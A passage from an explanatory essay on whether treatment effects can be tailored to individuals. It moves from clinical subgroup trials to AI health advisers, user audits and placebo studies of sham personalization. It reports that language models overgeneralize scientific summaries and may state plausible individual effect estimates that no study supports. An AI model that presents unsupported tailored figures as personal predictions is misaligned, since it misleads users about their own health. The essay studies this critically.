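The last figure rests on only five cases. If half of all supported claims were true, all five would fail about 3% of the time. The audit therefore suggests that most such claims are false, but it doesn't show that nearly all are. A retest that is too small can also miss a real difference. The firmest finding is that hardly anyone checks these claims. By July 2016, nobody had published a proper attempt to confirm 41 of the 46.

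*Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in cancer trials. It covered 379 large trials with 4,148 subgroup tests in total. Chance alone would make about 200 of those tests positive, yet only one trial corrected for this. The trials' researchers claimed 101 differences between subgroups. Sherry and colleagues rated the credibility of 94 of these claims as low or very low, 7 as moderate and none as high. Trials that missed their main goal ran more subgroup tests on average, as one would expect if researchers respond to a disappointing result by looking for a group that the treatment helped.

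In one of their examples, the ARTIST trial, adding radiotherapy to chemotherapy after surgery for stomach cancer made no overall difference to survival without a relapse, but it seemed to help patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. Researchers then ran ARTIST 2 in only those patients, and radiotherapy made no difference for them either.

### Diets and learning styles

In the DIETFITS trial, published in 2018, neither gene variants nor the amount of insulin a person produced after a dose of sugar predicted whether a low-fat or a low-carbohydrate diet would work better for them. People often hear that the right diet depends on their genes, and an early analysis of a small trial had suggested that certain gene variants determined which of these two diets worked better. To confirm this, Christopher Gardner and colleagues at Stanford randomly assigned 609 overweight adults to one of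 the diets for a year. The average weight loss was 5.3 kg on the low-fat diet and 6.0 kg on the low-carbohydrate one. A trial of this size could have missed a small benefit from matching people to diets, but not a benefit large enough to justify basing a diet plan on it.

On both diets, weight changes ranged from a loss of about 30 kg to a gain of about 10 kg. As with counts of responders, this range doesn't show that the people who gained weight were on the wrong diet, since they may have followed the advice less closely.

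Another kind of personal diet advice relies on glucose monitors worn on the skin. If a person's blood sugar rises sharply after rice but not after bread, an app may recommend bread. This works only if the same meal has a similar effect on the same person next time. In a 2015 study of 800 people in Israel, responses to simple test foods such as bread were fairly consistent. But in *Imprecision nutrition?* (2025), Kevin Hall's group at the US National Institutes of Health gave 30 adults the same full meals about a week apart while they lived on a research ward, and a person's two responses to an identical meal differed about as much as their responses to different meals. An app with only one reading per meal would therefore often recommend a food just because the reading happened to be lower that day.

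In education, the best-known version of matching is based on "learning styles": visual learners should get diagrams and verbal learners should get text. In 2008, Harold Pashler and colleagues described the evidence needed to support this idea. Researchers must sort students by style, randomly assign them to a teaching method and give everyone the same test. Each group should then do better with its own method. Suppose visual learners score 80 with diagrams and 70 with text, while verbal learners score 75 with diagrams and 65 with text. Both groups do 10 points better with diagrams, so there is no reason to ask students about their style.

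Pashler and colleagues found very few studies with a suitable design, and several of those contradicted the theory. In 2024 Virginia Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger pooled 21 studies and found a small average benefit from matching teaching to students' learning styles. But only about a quarter of the test results showed the pattern the theory requires, in which each group does better with its own method. They concluded that the benefit is too small and too rare to justify the effort. Some students do prefer diagrams, but there is little evidence that this preference predicts what will help them learn.

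### Where personalization has worked

Some treatments do work for one group and not another, and the difference shows up again and again. The lung cancer drug gefitinib blocks a protein called EGFR, which tells cells to grow. In some tumors a mutation leaves this protein permanently switched on, and the cancer depends on it. The IPASS trial, published in 2009, compared gefitinib with chemotherapy in 1,217 patients in East Asia. Among those whose tumors the researchers could test, these were the shares of patients whose tumors shrank substantially:

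| | Gefitinib | Chemotherapy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor has the mutation | 71% | 47% | 24 points better with gefitinib |
| Tumor lacks the mutation | 1% | 24% | 23 points worse with gefitinib |

The drug that worked better in one group worked worse in the other, which is the pattern learning styles would need to show. The effects differ by 47 points. A trial of about 100 patients, split evenly across the four combinations of group and drug, would usually detect a difference that large, whereas the imagined difference in aspirin's effect would take 45,000 patients to detect. Trials in Japan, China and Europe then compared similar targeted drugs with chemotherapy in patients with the mutation. In each trial, the targeted drug delayed the cancer's growth for longer.

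Genes can also affect how the body handles a drug. Clopidogrel, which prevents clots, does nothing until enzymes in the liver activate it, and some people inherit a weak version of the main one, CYP2C19. In the Chinese trial CHANCE, patients who had just had a minor stroke or a brief warning stroke took aspirin with or without clopidogrel. Adding clopidogrel cut the risk of another stroke within 90 days from 12.4% to 6.7% in people with the normal gene, but only from 10.8% to 9.4% in carriers of the weak version. A second trial, CHANCE-2, enrolled 6,412 carriers and gave half of them clopidogrel and the other half ticagrelor, which needs no activation. The risk of another stroke was 7.6% on clopidogrel and 6.0% on ticagrelor.

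But a known mechanism does not guarantee a difference that matters. In an earlier study of patients with heart disease, most of whom had no stent, clopidogrel worked about equally well whichever version of the gene they carried. A good overall result also does not prove that matching drugs to genes was responsible. In PREPARE, a European trial published in 2023, doctors used a test of 12 genes to adjust prescriptions. Among patients whose test results indicated a change, 21% had significant side effects, compared with 28% under usual care. The reduction was about the same among patients whose results indicated no change. Everyone knew who had been tested, so some of the improvement may reflect how patients and staff reported side effects.

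The questions reviewers use to judge subgroup claims explain much of the contrast between gefitinib and the failures. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* describes these questions, which include whether researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference, whether earlier evidence supported it, and whether a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation. For gefitinib, laboratory work had already pointed to the EGFR mutation, the difference was far too large to be luck, and later trials found it again. Researchers built the models of aspirin's effect from whatever the hospitals had recorded, with no particular reason to expect any of it to matter.

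Even the EGFR test gives a patient an average for people like her. Among patients with the mutation, tumors shrank in 71% of those who took gefitinib and 47% of those who had chemotherapy. By the limits for yes-or-no outcomes, the share whose tumors would shrink with gefitinib but not with chemotherapy could be anywhere from 24% to 53%. A positive result is an excellent reason to choose gefitinib first, but her doctor still can't promise that the drug will work.

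## What AI advisers actually tailor to the user

The models of aspirin's effect that failed on held-out patients had the right kind of data, from people randomly assigned to receive aspirin or no aspirin. An AI adviser usually lacks such data. It is a language model trained mainly on text, so it learns about treatments from articles, guidelines and web pages, and the studies behind them mostly report averages. Many advisers can also search for recent studies before answering, but these mostly report averages too.

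The user types some details about herself, and the adviser may also have her medical records, readings from her watch or phone, and notes on her earlier conversations. The software puts whatever seems relevant into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The answer then combines general knowledge about treatments with these facts about her.

*Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues, 2026) lists nine approaches to personalizing health models. One, PhysioLLM, puts a summary of the user's Fitbit data into the prompt of an existing chatbot. Another trains a model further to predict from wearable data how people will rate their own health. Only a few try to predict what a treatment would do, such as UniCure, which ranks cancer drugs by the changes in gene activity it predicts they will cause.

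A user's own data can also seem to answer questions that they can't. Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,370 health questions from Google Search, the Gemini chatbot and a Fitbit forum for *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*. One person wanted to know their average resting heart rate on days with a sleep score above 86, which takes only arithmetic. Another asked how their steps had affected their resting heart rate over the past month. That is a question about an individual effect, and the watch recorded only what their heart rate was, not what it would have been if they had walked more or less. If they walked less on days when they were ill, and illness raised their heart rate, walking would look more beneficial than it was. Without something like an N-of-1 trial, the data don't show what the walking did.

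### Four things an adviser can tailor

An adviser can tailor its wording, its choice of topics, its safety checks and its estimate of the treatment's effect. Suppose the 58-year-old user with a systolic pressure of 156 has connected her medical records, which show gout, and asks which blood pressure drug to discuss with her doctor. The adviser suggests amlodipine and tells her to expect a fall of about 8 mm Hg, the average in a set of trials invented for this example.

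| What the adviser tailors | What she receives | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Plain language, and a tip about taking the pill before her walk to work | Her messages |
| Choice of topics | Advice on eating less salt, but none on taking up exercise | Her habits |
| Safety checks | A warning about hydrochlorothiazide, which can trigger gout | Her records and research on side effects |
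| Estimated effect | A fall of about 8 mm Hg | The average in the trials |

If a 44-year-old neighbor who runs, eats little salt and has never had gout asks the same question, he gets different wording and topics, and no warning about hydrochlorothiazide. But if he asks about amlodipine, he too is told to expect his blood pressure to fall by about 8. The first three rows of the table depend on who is asking, but the fourth doesn't. Nothing in her messages or records shows whether amlodipine would lower her pressure by 2 or by 14.

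The other tailoring is still useful. The gout warning could spare her a painful attack, and she loses little by avoiding hydrochlorothiazide because the two drugs lower blood pressure about equally on average. Hydrochlorothiazide makes gout attacks more likely, not certain, so this warning also rests on group evidence. She can still act on it without knowing exactly what the drug would do to her.

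Leaving out personal details can also mislead people. Early in 2026, Google withdrew AI-written search summaries about normal liver test ranges after The Guardian found misleading information in them, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*. One objection was that the summaries gave ranges without accounting for age or sex.

The adviser could also tailor the fourth row, for example by telling the user to expect a fall of 10 because she eats a lot of salt. This would be a better estimate if trials had found a larger average effect in people who eat a lot of salt, though it would still be a conditional average. Without such a finding, the figure would sound better but wouldn't be a better estimate. A language model can easily produce a plausible adjustment that no study supports, so a figure that changes with the user's details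 isn't evidence of real tailoring.

### When a model could recommend the best treatment for one person

Konigorski and colleagues give three conditions, any one of which would allow a model trained on population data to recommend the best treatment for a particular person:

1. The treatment works for everyone all the time.
2. The model has enough information about the situation, and the treatment always works for everyone in that situation.
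3. The model has enough information about both the situation and the person, and has learned which treatment is best for every combination of the two.

The first is rarely true, as Konigorski and colleagues acknowledge. Where it is true, the adviser doesn't need to know anything about the user. It also isn't quite enough to justify giving everyone the same advice, because a treatment that works for everyone may not be the best one for everyone. Even if lisinopril and amlodipine both lowered every patient's blood pressure, some patients would do better on one and some on the other, as the PHYSIC trial found.

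The second condition is more realistic. It is nearly met when a conscious person with diabetes has blood glucose that is too low, because knowing that is enough to recommend sugar. But few drugs for long-term conditions work so reliably, even when doctors know exactly what to test for. Gefitinib, for example, does not substantially shrink every lung tumor with the EGFR mutation.

An adviser with access to someone's full medical records meets the third condition only if the records include everything that changes the treatment's effect and the model has learned how those things change it. For most treatments, nobody knows what those things are. Konigorski and colleagues ask for a model that is "complex enough", but complexity can't make up for missing data. A model can learn which of two drugs suits a certain kind of patient only from comparisons of the two drugs in such patients, and published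 averages contain few of these. Even in the simulated education trials, where recorded characteristics fully determined the effects, the best method missed more than half of the variation in those effects.

Konigorski and colleagues add that the effect may change over time, and that for rare diseases there is little or no data to learn from. They conclude that models can't replace N-of-1 trials and propose using the two together.

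The paper cites the failure of Chekroud and colleagues' schizophrenia models in new trials, but this evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. It describes the trials' populations as similar, though they ranged from teenagers to older adults, and the models predicted remission rather than benefit from the drug.

An adviser's recommendation can fail all three conditions and still turn out to be the best one, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When nothing better is available, the treatment with the best average result among similar people is usually the right one to try first, though the adviser can't promise that it is the best one for the user.

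### What current products claim

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a small group of users on January 7, 2026, as a separate space within its chatbot. People could connect medical records (in the US only), Apple Health, and apps such as MyFitnessPal. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI promised responses "more relevant and useful to you" and said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Users could also write instructions about what to focus on, which sensitive topics to avoid and how to frame the answers. These instructions change the topics and wording of the answers but don't affect how well a treatment works.

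On July 23, OpenAI began rolling out its health feature to all adult users in the US. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70% of health conversations among people with early access took place outside the separate health space, so ChatGPT can now draw on connected health data in any conversation, though by default it asks permission first. OpenAI also reported that more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January.

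The examples in the July announcement are modest. ChatGPT can consider a dietary restriction when someone is choosing a restaurant, or a recent injury when they are planning a weekend with their family. A screenshot shows it recommending a 25-minute brisk walk after dinner to someone who had missed a workout. These safety checks and choices of topic can be useful, but ChatGPT doesn't predict in any of the examples how much a treatment will help the user.

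But OpenAI also describes the responses as "grounded in your own health information", which a user could easily misunderstand. Her records can support a statement about her cholesterol over the past five years, but not one about what a statin would do to it, unless she has taken one before. Even then, the records contain only a before-and-after comparison.

The safety checks depend on accurate and complete records. OpenAI warns that a medication may stay on the list after someone stops taking it, and asks users to add missing conditions and correct old information. If her records hadn't listed her gout, the adviser would have had no reason to warn her about hydrochlorothiazide.

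Anthropic announced similar connections to health records for its chatbot Claude in January 2026. Verily, a health technology company that began as part of Google, has an assistant called Violet for people with symptoms. According to Verily (2026), Violet first checks the patient's medical history for anything that calls for specialized care, such as pregnancy or a transplant. It then asks about the symptoms, retrieves relevant test results and medications, narrows down the possible conditions and recommends a next step, with a bias towards caution. Violet, too, uses the patient's data mainly to choose questions and avoid harm. If someone with a transplant has a fever, the transplant should affect how quickly they see a doctor, but deciding that doesn't require an estimate of any drug's effect on that person.

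### What Google's raters judged

Google's Personal Health Agent, which Heydari and colleagues studied, is a research prototype built on the Gemini 2.0 models. One part analyzes data from wearable devices, another interprets the results using medical knowledge and the user's records, and a third acts as a coach.

In one example, a user asks about their biggest sleep problem. The agent replies that deep sleep makes up about 12.7% of the user's total, below a recommended 20–25%, and that their "readiness" score is also low. It adds that the two are probably related, then asks about bedtime habits. Within a few sentences, the answer moves from the user's own figure of 12.7% to claims about people in general, namely the recommended range and the link between deep sleep and readiness.

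The evaluation was large, with ten tasks, more than 7,000 ratings and other annotations, and about 1,100 hours of human work. These were the tasks in which people judged the agent's answers or conversations:

| Task | Who judged it | Ratings | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalizing answers to medical questions | 17 end users | 1,700 | 13 |
| Interpreting wearable data, lab results and surveys | 5 physicians | 300 | 77 |
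| Coaching | 31 end users | 62 | 48 |
| Coaching | Health coaches, 3 per conversation | 186 | 90 |
| The whole system | 20 end users | 3,000 | 500 |
| The whole system | 5 health coaches | 750 | 270 |

In the top row, 17 people without medical training rated "personalization", defined as adapting an answer to the context and to information about the user. They spent 13 hours on 1,700 ratings, less than half a minute each. That is long enough to notice whether an answer mentions the user's age and medications, but not to work out whether those details should change the advice.

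*The anatomy of a personal health agent*, a summary on Google's research site (Xu and Heydari, 2025), reports that end users found the answers from Google's agent more personalized and trustworthy, and that clinicians found its summaries of health data more relevant. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the agent beat Gemini on personal health tasks but that 17% of its summaries had safety gaps. So an answer can be better tailored overall and still lack the tailoring that matters most for avoiding harm. The version of the study later published in *Nature*, also titled *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, reports that language models remain unreliable at reasoning about long series of measurements, such as those a watch produces.

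None of the ten tasks measured whether the advice worked for people who took it. If the agent told the woman with high blood pressure that amlodipine would work especially well for her because she walks to work, raters might well find the answer more personal than one that gave the trial average, even if no study supported the claim. Google Research's *Towards better health conversations*, a separate study of chatbots that ask questions before answering, reports that participants perceived this style as more personal. That finding also doesn't show whether anyone's health improved.

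Finding out whether tailored advice works better than general advice would take a randomized trial, and even that would show only whether tailoring helps on average.

### The same question from twelve people

Another way to find out what an adviser tailors is to ask it the same question as different people. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) did this with advice on quitting smoking. The researchers wrote introductions for twelve imaginary users, aged 16, 21, 40 or 68, who described themselves as novices, fairly well informed or experts. Each user asked how to quit smoking, how to quit with gummies, how to quit with a necklace, and how to quit while pregnant. In April and May 2026, the researchers put every combination of user and question to six models, five times with an extra instruction and five times without it, which produced 2,880 responses.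 Software then searched the responses for seven kinds of fact, such as withdrawal symptoms and nicotine replacement.

The extra instruction told the models to give every user the same core facts where relevant, whatever the user's apparent age or expertise. These are the shares of responses that named a prescription drug for quitting smoking, with 60 responses behind each figure:

| Model | Age 16 | Age 40 | Age 16, with instruction | Age 40, with instruction |
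|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 65% | 87% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 88% | 83% | 83% |
| Grok 4.3 | 55% | 98% | 75% | 75% |

Without the instruction, every model named the drugs less often to 16-year-olds than to any other age group. The rate for 16-year-olds was 32 to 67 percentage points below the highest rate for any age group.

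Some of this gap may be reasonable caution. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which writes guidelines for doctors, recommends these drugs for most adults who smoke but considers the evidence in adolescents insufficient. But Yousefi and colleagues point out that a model can mention a drug and explain why it isn't the first choice at 16. Their software couldn't distinguish a recommendation from a warning, so equal percentages are not necessarily the right goal.

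The pregnancy question has the same weakness. Yousefi and colleagues write that all six models recommended the drugs to pregnant users when the instruction not to do so was left out. But they report only that 62–90% of those responses named one of the drugs, and some may have named it as something to avoid. When the researchers read a sample of responses written with the instruction, none recommended one.

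The results for experts are harder to defend, because the medical guidance is the same whatever a smoker knows. In five of the six models, self-described experts received fewer facts than novices. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet, which gave experts an average of 2.7 of the 7 facts and novices 4.2. In one case, a 40-year-old lung specialist who secretly smoked asked how to quit and got an answer that included two of the seven facts and was largely about shame. The models may have assumed that experts already know the basics. But someone who gives an adviser more information to get a better answer may get a less complete one.

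The imaginary users also differed in their occupations and smoking histories, so these patterns don't isolate the effect of age or expertise. No human readers checked the software's counts. In one model, Grok, the instruction halved the length of responses, and the share that mentioned health risks fell from 83% to 63% on the questions that weren't about pregnancy.

In this audit, the choice of topics varied, and the safety checks varied in part. The audit did not examine whether a model could predict which smokers a drug would help, and the short introductions contained no information that would have made such a prediction possible.

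### From a trial's average to a promise

An adviser can start from the right average and still turn it into an unsupported claim about the user. For example, a trial might report that "the drug lowered systolic pressure by an average of 6 mm Hg". A summary might shorten this to "the drug lowers blood pressure", and an adviser might then tell the user that the drug will lower hers. The summary leaves out the average and the people it came from, and the adviser then applies the general claim to one person.

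Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee measured the first kind of change in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). They asked ten models to summarize scientific abstracts and articles, and compared 4,900 summaries with the originals. A summary overgeneralized if it dropped the limits on whom a finding applied to, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. Most of the models did this, and the worst three overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of containing a broad generalization were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries by human experts. The models overgeneralized more when they were asked to avoid inaccuracies.

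The rates may well have changed, since none of the ten models is still current. Broad statements can also be true, since some drugs do lower blood pressure in nearly everyone. But Peters and Chin-Yee studied summaries written for no particular reader, so they did not test how often models go from a broad statement to one about "you". An adviser that knows the user's age, habits and medical history has an additional reason to do so.

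The main tests of health advice seem unlikely to catch a model that fails to make clear that a predicted benefit is a group average. OpenAI evaluates its models with HealthBench, in which physicians write criteria for judging each response. It says its health tests assess qualities including accuracy, safety, communication, context awareness, completeness and appropriate escalation (sending people to a doctor when they need one). It also reports that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a harder version. The closest HealthBench comes to testing for this omission is a set of conversations that test how models respond under uncertainty. A physician could write a criterion about the source of an estimate for a particular conversation, but no major health benchmark appears to check for the omission routinely. The adviser in the blood pressure example could earn credit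 for context by mentioning the gout and for accuracy by giving the figure of 8, without telling the user that her neighbor would have been given the same figure.

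## How people react to advice presented as personal

Researchers have tested how people react to advice based on what the adviser knows about them, and to generic advice that is only called personal. Some experiments vary how much a chatbot knows about its users. Others give everyone the same treatment but tell only some people that it was chosen for them, to isolate the effect of the label.

### Chatbots that know the user

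In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of a chatbot at Google DeepMind. Each of the 992 participants talked to one randomly assigned version about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no information about the person. Another received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. The third received a profile based on a long survey about the person's life, personality and hobbies.

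The two personalized groups noticed the difference, rating the chatbot 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations higher than the control group did on how well it knew them and adapted to them. But after the first conversation they were less willing than the control group to take its advice, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the survey group. Willingness then rose in all three groups, and the gap narrowed but did not close.

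Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they have built any rapport. This explanation doesn't fit the memory group, whose chatbot had no memories to use on the first day. But that chatbot had the same instructions on how to personalize as the survey group's chatbot, and according to a footnote, these instructions may explain the gap. People may have disliked a chatbot that tried to sound personal, or the instructions may have changed its advice in some other way.

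Most other measures showed no effect of personalization. People in every group came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful as the days passed. At the end, participants had to list plausible new uses for a household object, with suggestions from an AI. The personalized groups accepted no more impossible suggestions than the control group. The memory group accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average (p = 0.027), but this was one of many exploratory comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance.

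That study measured willingness to take advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked people what they had actually done. They recruited 2,302 UK adults for a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. For half of those with a problem, the chatbot could see their demographic details and their answers to earlier questionnaires. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed its advice:

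| Conversation | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Hobbies | 59.5% |
| Personal problem, chatbot without the person's details | 73.6% |
| Personal problem, chatbot with the person's details | 77.7% |

Giving the chatbot personal details raised the figure by about 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from just above 0 to 8. The gap between hobbies and problems was larger, but it may have little to do with how persuasive the chatbot was, since people with a problem have more reason to act.

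Luettgau and colleagues think personal details probably made the advice more feasible and useful. A chatbot that knows someone works nights can avoid suggesting a morning run. People may also have followed the advice because it sounded personal, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Following the advice left people with practically the same well-being at follow-up as talking about hobbies did. People whose chatbot had their personal details did slightly better than those whose chatbot didn't, by 0.05 on a combined well-being score (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08), but no better than the hobby group. No group skipped the conversation, so the trial can't show whether talking to the chatbot did any good.

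The figures for following advice come from people's own reports, which may overstate it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured a decision directly in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants made a donation decision with real incentives after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and also more sycophantic. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups. The experiment didn't vary how personal the advice was, but it shows that people can be more impressed by an adviser without acting any differently.

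### Clearer explanations and more unsupported claims

Personalization may help people understand medical research, according to a small study by Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*. Fifty people without medical training each read summaries of six Cochrane reviews. The first three were Cochrane's own plain-language summaries. For the other three, the reader first asked a chatbot at least three questions, and a model then wrote a new summary based on that conversation.

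The average comprehension score was 9.83 with the personalized summaries and 9.03 with Cochrane's, a difference of 0.80 (95% interval 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 readers, 27 scored higher with the personalized summaries and 13 scored lower. But everyone read Cochrane's summaries first, so practice may have raised their scores on the personalized ones. Asking questions may also help people learn, whatever the summary says.

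Readers rated the personalized summaries higher on all nine qualities in the questionnaire, including how well the text suited their needs (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.7). These ratings had almost no correlation with comprehension, so someone who says an explanation suits her may have understood it no better than someone who disliked it.

In a separate test, Chan and colleagues had five models write summaries with and without a profile of the reader. They used GPT-5.2, one of the five, to check all the summaries against the original reviews and other medical literature. The errors were mainly in background explanations the models added. In GPT-5.2's summaries, the literature supported 64% of these claims without a profile and 51% with one. Claims about the review itself were much more reliable, at 98% without a profile and 95% with one. The checker saw only five short extracts, so some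 of the unsupported claims may be true. But all five models had lower factual scores with a profile.

The form of the profile also mattered. When researchers presented the reader's details as a first-person life story, the small model Qwen3-4B reinforced a bias about a protected group in 6.5% of its summaries, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 never did.

Readers may not notice such errors. In the main study, they judged the personalized summaries more faithful to the research than Cochrane's summaries, even though the reviews' own authors or editors had written the latter.

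### The label without the tailoring

Researchers can use sham personalization to separate the effect of feeling known from the effect of better advice. They give everyone the same treatment but tell only some people that it was tailored to them.

In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023) told healthy young adults that a machine would reduce the pain of heat applied to their arms. The machine was a defunct electrical stimulator with dials and flashing lights. Everyone gave a saliva sample and had electrodes attached to their fingers. The experimenters told half of the participants that these tests would be used to adjust the machine to their genes and physiology, then turned the dials in front of them. They told the other half that the tests were to check whether they could take part.

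To make the machine convincing, the researchers first demonstrated it while secretly turning down the heat. They then kept the heat constant and compared pain ratings with the machine on and off:

| Participants | Fall in pain when told it was personalized | Fall in pain when told it worked in general |
|---|---|---|
| 17, in a first study | 38% | 19% |
| 85, in a second study | 11% | 3% |

In the larger study, these falls were 5.8 and 1.4 points on a 100-point scale, so the label added 4.4 points. Sandra and colleagues describe the effect as small, and note that even the full 11% is near the bottom of the 10–20% range that guidelines treat as the smallest change that matters to patients. The same team has replicated the effect once, and it was smaller in the larger sample, as often happens with effects first found in very small studies.

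The reason for the effect is unclear. Expectations after the demonstration did not differ significantly between the groups, averaging 6.7 out of 10 in the personalized group and 6.0 in the other, so the obvious explanation, that people expect more from a personalized machine, is not well supported.

*Placebo Effects in Precision Medicine* (Sandra, 2021) tested a supposed algorithm, which is closer to an AI adviser, and found no benefit from presenting a treatment as personal. Young adults with depressive symptoms but no diagnosis all followed the same two-week exercise program. Some heard that an algorithm trained on data from hundreds of thousands of people had picked it as the best treatment for them. Among the 40 people in the analysis, scores on a 63-point depression questionnaire fell by 11.9 points in that group and 10.4 in the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. The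 two groups also completed about as many sessions. But the study was small enough to miss a moderate benefit, and the claim about the algorithm did not raise people's expectations, so they may not have found it convincing.

Written advice has given more positive results. Webb (2005), in *Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?*, sent 205 smokers either a standard booklet or one that looked highly personalized. Smokers who got the personalized-looking booklet rated it higher, were readier to quit and made more progress towards quitting. A letter sent beforehand to raise expectations of the booklet also made smokers readier to quit. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 240 smokers received booklets with identical advice but different amounts of apparent tailoring. The more personal a booklet looked, the better people rated it, but the effects on readiness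 to quit and on confidence were only trends.

*Optimizing expectations in an internet- and mobile-based intervention for depression* describes the plan for another such trial. All participants get the same online program, but the app tells some participants that the researchers chose the parts best suited to them.

Believing that an AI is helping can also raise people's expectations of themselves. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), 369 people in one experiment and 100 in another solved word puzzles. Some believed that an adaptive AI was supporting them, although there was no AI. They expected to do better, and after finishing they still thought they had. People with higher expectations solved more puzzles, but this correlation doesn't show that the belief improved performance, since good solvers have reason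 to expect more of themselves.

Most of these outcomes depend on how people feel or what they choose to do. If an adviser tells the user with high blood pressure that it chose amlodipine especially for her, she might feel better about the drug and remember to take it more often. There is no reason to think hearing this would change how the drug acts on her arteries.

The label also complicates research on real tailoring. If people do better with a tailored program than with a standard one, the benefit could come from the tailoring or from being told the program was tailored. A fair trial would therefore give the comparison group a standard program labeled as tailored.

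### Descriptions that seem to fit

People often accept general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves. In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them what he said was an individual profile. Everyone received the same text, drawn largely from an astrology book. It told them, for example, that they tended to be critical of themselves. The students rated the profile's accuracy at about 4.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5.

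Psychologists call this the Barnum effect and have reproduced it many times. Apparent tailoring makes it stronger. In a 1970s experiment, C. R. Snyder gave everyone the same horoscope. Those told it was true of people in general rated its accuracy at about 3.2 out of 5. The rating was about 3.8 among those he had first asked for their year and month of birth, and about 4.4 among those he had also asked for the day.

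An adviser that asks many questions before it answers may benefit in the same way. Suppose it recommends a once-a-day pill to a user "because you lead a busy life and sometimes forget things". She may well feel understood, as would almost anyone given that reason. These experiments tested whether people accept descriptions of their personality, not whether they follow medical advice, so they show only that feeling understood is poor evidence that advice is tailored.

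### What happens when an AI says it is unsure

An adviser could correct a false impression of precision by saying how uncertain it is. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimate how often the models are right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence, people got better at judging its accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

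Expressing more uncertainty isn't always better. In a 2025 experiment by Zhengtao Xu, Tianqi Song and Yi-Chieh Lee, 156 people played a word-guessing game with help from a language model. They trusted the model more and played better when it expressed a medium amount of uncertainty than when it expressed a lot or very little. This is weak evidence about which level is best, because each of the six groups had only about 26 people and they were playing a game instead of making a real decision.

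Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people trusted them less, agreed with them less often and got more questions right. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Such warnings improve decisions only if they make people doubt the AI's wrong answers more than its correct ones. A model that hedged every answer would make people doubt the correct ones too.

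Research on communicating numbers and risks is similarly mixed. In five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. In a 2011 study by Paul Han and colleagues, 240 adults received hypothetical estimates of their own risk of bowel cancer. They worried more when the estimate was a range than when it was a single number, especially if the range was shown in text rather than a picture. The extra worry did not appear in a second experiment that explained the range better.

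### The average and the spread around it

In most of these experiments, the uncertainty was about whether an answer or estimate was correct. An adviser that recommends a treatment must also account for differences between people. Suppose trials show that a drug lowers systolic pressure by an average of 8 mm Hg, with a 95% interval from 7 to 9. The interval covers only the average, so individual effects could still range from 2 to 14. A user who reads "7 to 9" could easily mistake it for the range of results she can expect.

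Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman tested a related confusion in 2020. Participants imagined competing in a boulder-sliding contest and decided how much to pay for a special boulder that would slide further. Some saw a chart with a 95% interval for the average distance. Others saw a much wider interval that would contain 95% of individual slides. The averages were the same, but people who saw the narrower interval offered more and overestimated how much the special boulder would help.

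Experts make the same mistake. In experiments published in 2023, Sam Zhang and colleagues showed research findings to medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Those who saw only the uncertainty about the average tended to overestimate the effect of a treatment. Those who also saw the spread of individual results had a more accurate picture, and they did not find the research less credible overall.

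This is the most relevant evidence for AI advisers, because it suggests that a precise average can make advice sound more certain for one person than it is. But participants in both studies saw the spread of outcomes, which can be wide even if a treatment does the same for everyone. Neither study included a warning that a treatment may do a lot for some people and nothing for others, so it is uncertain whether such a warning would help people choose well or only discourage them from taking a drug worth trying.

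### Longer use and serious decisions

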